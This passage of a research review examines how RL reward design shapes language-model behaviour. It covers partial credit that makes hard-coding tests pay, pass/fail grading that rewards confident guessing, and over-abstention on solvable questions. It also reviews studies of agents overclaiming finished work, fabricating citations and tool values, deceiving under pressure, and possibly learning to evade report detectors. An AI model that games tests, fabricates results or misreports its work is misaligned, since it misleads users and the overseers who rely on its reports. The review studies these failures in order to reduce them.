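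Even when rewards rank attempts correctly, too much credit for failures can make success not worth attempting. Suppose hard-coding always passes seven of ten tests, while an honest repair either succeeds or fails with three tests passed on average. The table shows how often honest repairs must succeed to get a higher average reward than hard-coding, for different weights on partial credit.

| Weight on partial credit | Reward for hard-coding | Success rate honest repairs need |
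|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 4% |
| 0 (pass/fail) | 0 | Anything above 0% |

Policies fall short of these rates most often on hard problems, where researchers have the most reason to use partial credit. Reducing the weight on partial credit helps, except in groups where every attempt fails. In those groups, GRPO cancels the size of the credit, as it did in *TSPO*, so hard-coding gets the same large advantage as it would at full weight.

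The score must also keep tracking progress as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues found that a policy that earns credit for each numbered step learns to write more steps. Checking a score only on failures from before training is therefore not enough. Early in Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' experiment, failed programs that ran were probably closer to correct than those that crashed, but this stopped being true once the models learned to submit empty programs.

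## Abstaining and admitting failure when both score zero

A model that answers "I don't know" has not solved the problem, so it scores 0 under a pass/fail label, the same as a model that gives a confident wrong answer. But after an honest "I don't know" or "I could not finish this", the person asking knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer may mislead them.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. Under pass/fail grading, guessing earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining is better. For a penalty L and a chance p of being right, guessing beats abstaining when

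p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for guessing at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail) | Anything above 0% | +0.30 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 |

A score of 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

GRPO turns this difference into a penalty on abstaining. If four of eight attempts abstain and the other four guess with a 30% chance each, at least one guess is right 76% of the time. Every abstention in the group then gets a negative advantage. Abstentions never succeed, so they never get a positive advantage to offset this penalty.

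### The argument that grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this incentive helps explain why language models still state plausible falsehoods, or *hallucinations*. They say hallucinations start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine, SWE-bench, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a wrong patch.

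A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. In the last column, each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

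o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table therefore came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer the questions.

The researchers also had four larger models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro) but raised their scores when each wrong answer lost 1 point. Stating the scoring rule in the question made the models abstain more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the answer-twice check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

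These results show that accuracy rankings favor models that guess, but not that training on such scores made the models guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. There are other explanations too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input, and evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and how serious an error is.

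### Training with a third score

Reinforcement learning experiments can test the label directly. For *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which GRPO treats the same as 1 and 0. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

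| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The two-way reward suppressed abstention: the model trained with it abstained less than both the untrained model and the model trained with the finer, three-way reward. Only the reward differed between the two trained models, so this is much cleaner evidence of suppression than the experiments on partly correct reasoning. The three-way reward halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time.

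Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above (1 + r)/2.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

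Abstention rose with the threshold, as the calculation predicts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Models that abstain too much

A model can also learn to withhold answers it knows, which is called *over-abstention*. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested R-Tuning, an imitation method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it could not answer in earlier sampling. On grade-school math, which was outside its training data, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%, while the untrained model solved 83.0%.

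Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of questions from web searches, without retrieval:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Pass/fail reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
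| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |

A model that is 30% sure should abstain when a wrong answer loses 1 point, so fewer right answers do not by themselves prove that a model abstains too often. The three-way reward is meant to maximize the score in the last column, where it did much better than pass/fail but fell 2.6 points short of KARL, so some of its abstentions were probably mistakes. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained far more, on 83.0% of questions, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% before training to 11.9%.

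Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. Abstaining scores higher in these groups, so it always gets a positive advantage. If the model abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

KARL instead rewards abstaining only when no attempt in the group is right. If any attempt is right, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. The method also first trains the model on part of the data with a pass/fail reward, so that it learns to answer more questions before it learns when to abstain. But KARL partly brings back the incentive to guess. Suppose one attempt abstains and the other seven guess, each with a 30% chance of being right. At least one guess is right 92% of the time, and the abstention then scores −1.

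*TIAR* (2026) instead adjusts the score for abstaining gradually, setting it to 1 − 2p, where p is the estimated chance of a right answer. Abstaining therefore earns 0.4 when p is 30% and −0.4 when p is 70%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that penalties can make a model stop answering questions it can solve. The conditions include that answering everything would lose points on average and that the same parameters control abstention on many questions, so hard questions push the model to abstain on easy ones too. As the model stops answering, the push from the reward and the usual pull toward its original behavior both weaken. They are proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the chance of answering, so they are about 25 times weaker at 1% than at 50%. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the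 training curve appears to show improvement. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one test stopped answering questions it could still solve.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If seven attempts abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. The model therefore learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure, even if the penalty was meant to require 90%.

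### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach has the model always answer and say how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe RLCR, which uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. A pass/fail reward would give it 0.3 either way. Accurate confidence always earns the most, and the average is then p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

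The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other data sets. The confidence gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Confidence gap | Accuracy, other tasks | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
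| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR did not reduce wrong answers on HotpotQA (37.9%, against 37.0% with pass/fail), because the model never abstained. Its advantage is that a system using the model can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold. Part of this advantage may come from practice, since the pass/fail model did not state its confidence during training. Che and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the model reports its confidence during training and abstains only after deployment.

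### Honest reports of failure

A coding agent that cannot finish a repair can admit failure or claim success. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks give both the same score, so the agent loses no points for a false claim.

However, agents have less incentive to make false claims than to guess, because a guess may be right, but a false report cannot make failing code pass its tests. If the report doesn't affect the score, training gives honest and false reports of the same failed work the same advantage, so it favors neither. False claims raise the average score only if they sometimes fool the grader, as they might when a person or another model reads the report. If 10% of false claims succeed, they score 0.1 on average, while honest reports of failure score 0.

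*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left work undone and gave misleading reports. It suggests two possible explanations but tested neither. Graders may have preferred claims of complete work to honest accounts of partial work. It may also be that during training, agents nearly always did the work they reported, so they never learned to distinguish doing work from reporting it.

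Naboulsi compared models before and after post-training, using 12 saved versions and 900 questions. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 points more in the post-trained models than in the original ones. But the increase was not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate, and the models may simply have become better at following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward caused the increase would require changing the reward during training.

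*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) varied the type of tool failure and the prompt, and measured how often a model stated a value that its tool had not returned. When the tool reported an error, the rate was at most 1.2%. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, the rate was 30.2% to 46.5%, and it was highest with the prompt that most firmly demanded a final answer. With corrupted data, though, that prompt produced fewer false values than two others. Whether the tool reported the failure affected the rate much more than the prompt did, so this model's training had not removed its ability to report a failure honestly.

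*DecepEval* (2026) found that agents deceived more under pressure in all three kinds of task it tested. In one coding case, the instructions warned that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty, and the agent overstated what it had finished. The instructions also urged quick delivery, so the warning may not have been the only cause.

None of these studies isolates how the training label affects honest reports of failure. That would require training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one that scores 0 for every failure and one that scores higher for failures it reports honestly. The experiments on factual questions come closest, but they measure whether a model abstains before answering, not whether it describes its work accurately.

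Rewarding admissions of failure could also teach agents to give up. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a fixed reward for stopping partway through its reasoning. If stopping earns 0.3, success earns 1 and failure earns 0, an agent with a 25% chance of success earns more on average by stopping.

A separate score for the report would avoid this. If an accurate report earns 0.3 whatever the outcome, an honest success earns 1.3, an honest failure 0.3 and a false claim of success 0. The agent then loses nothing by continuing to try. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends scoring reports separately by checking each claim against the record of the work. In one example, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one it had added only the supporting import. The paper warns that training against an imperfect detector may teach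 agents to evade it. It also leaves open whether such feedback would make reports more accurate without slowing the work.
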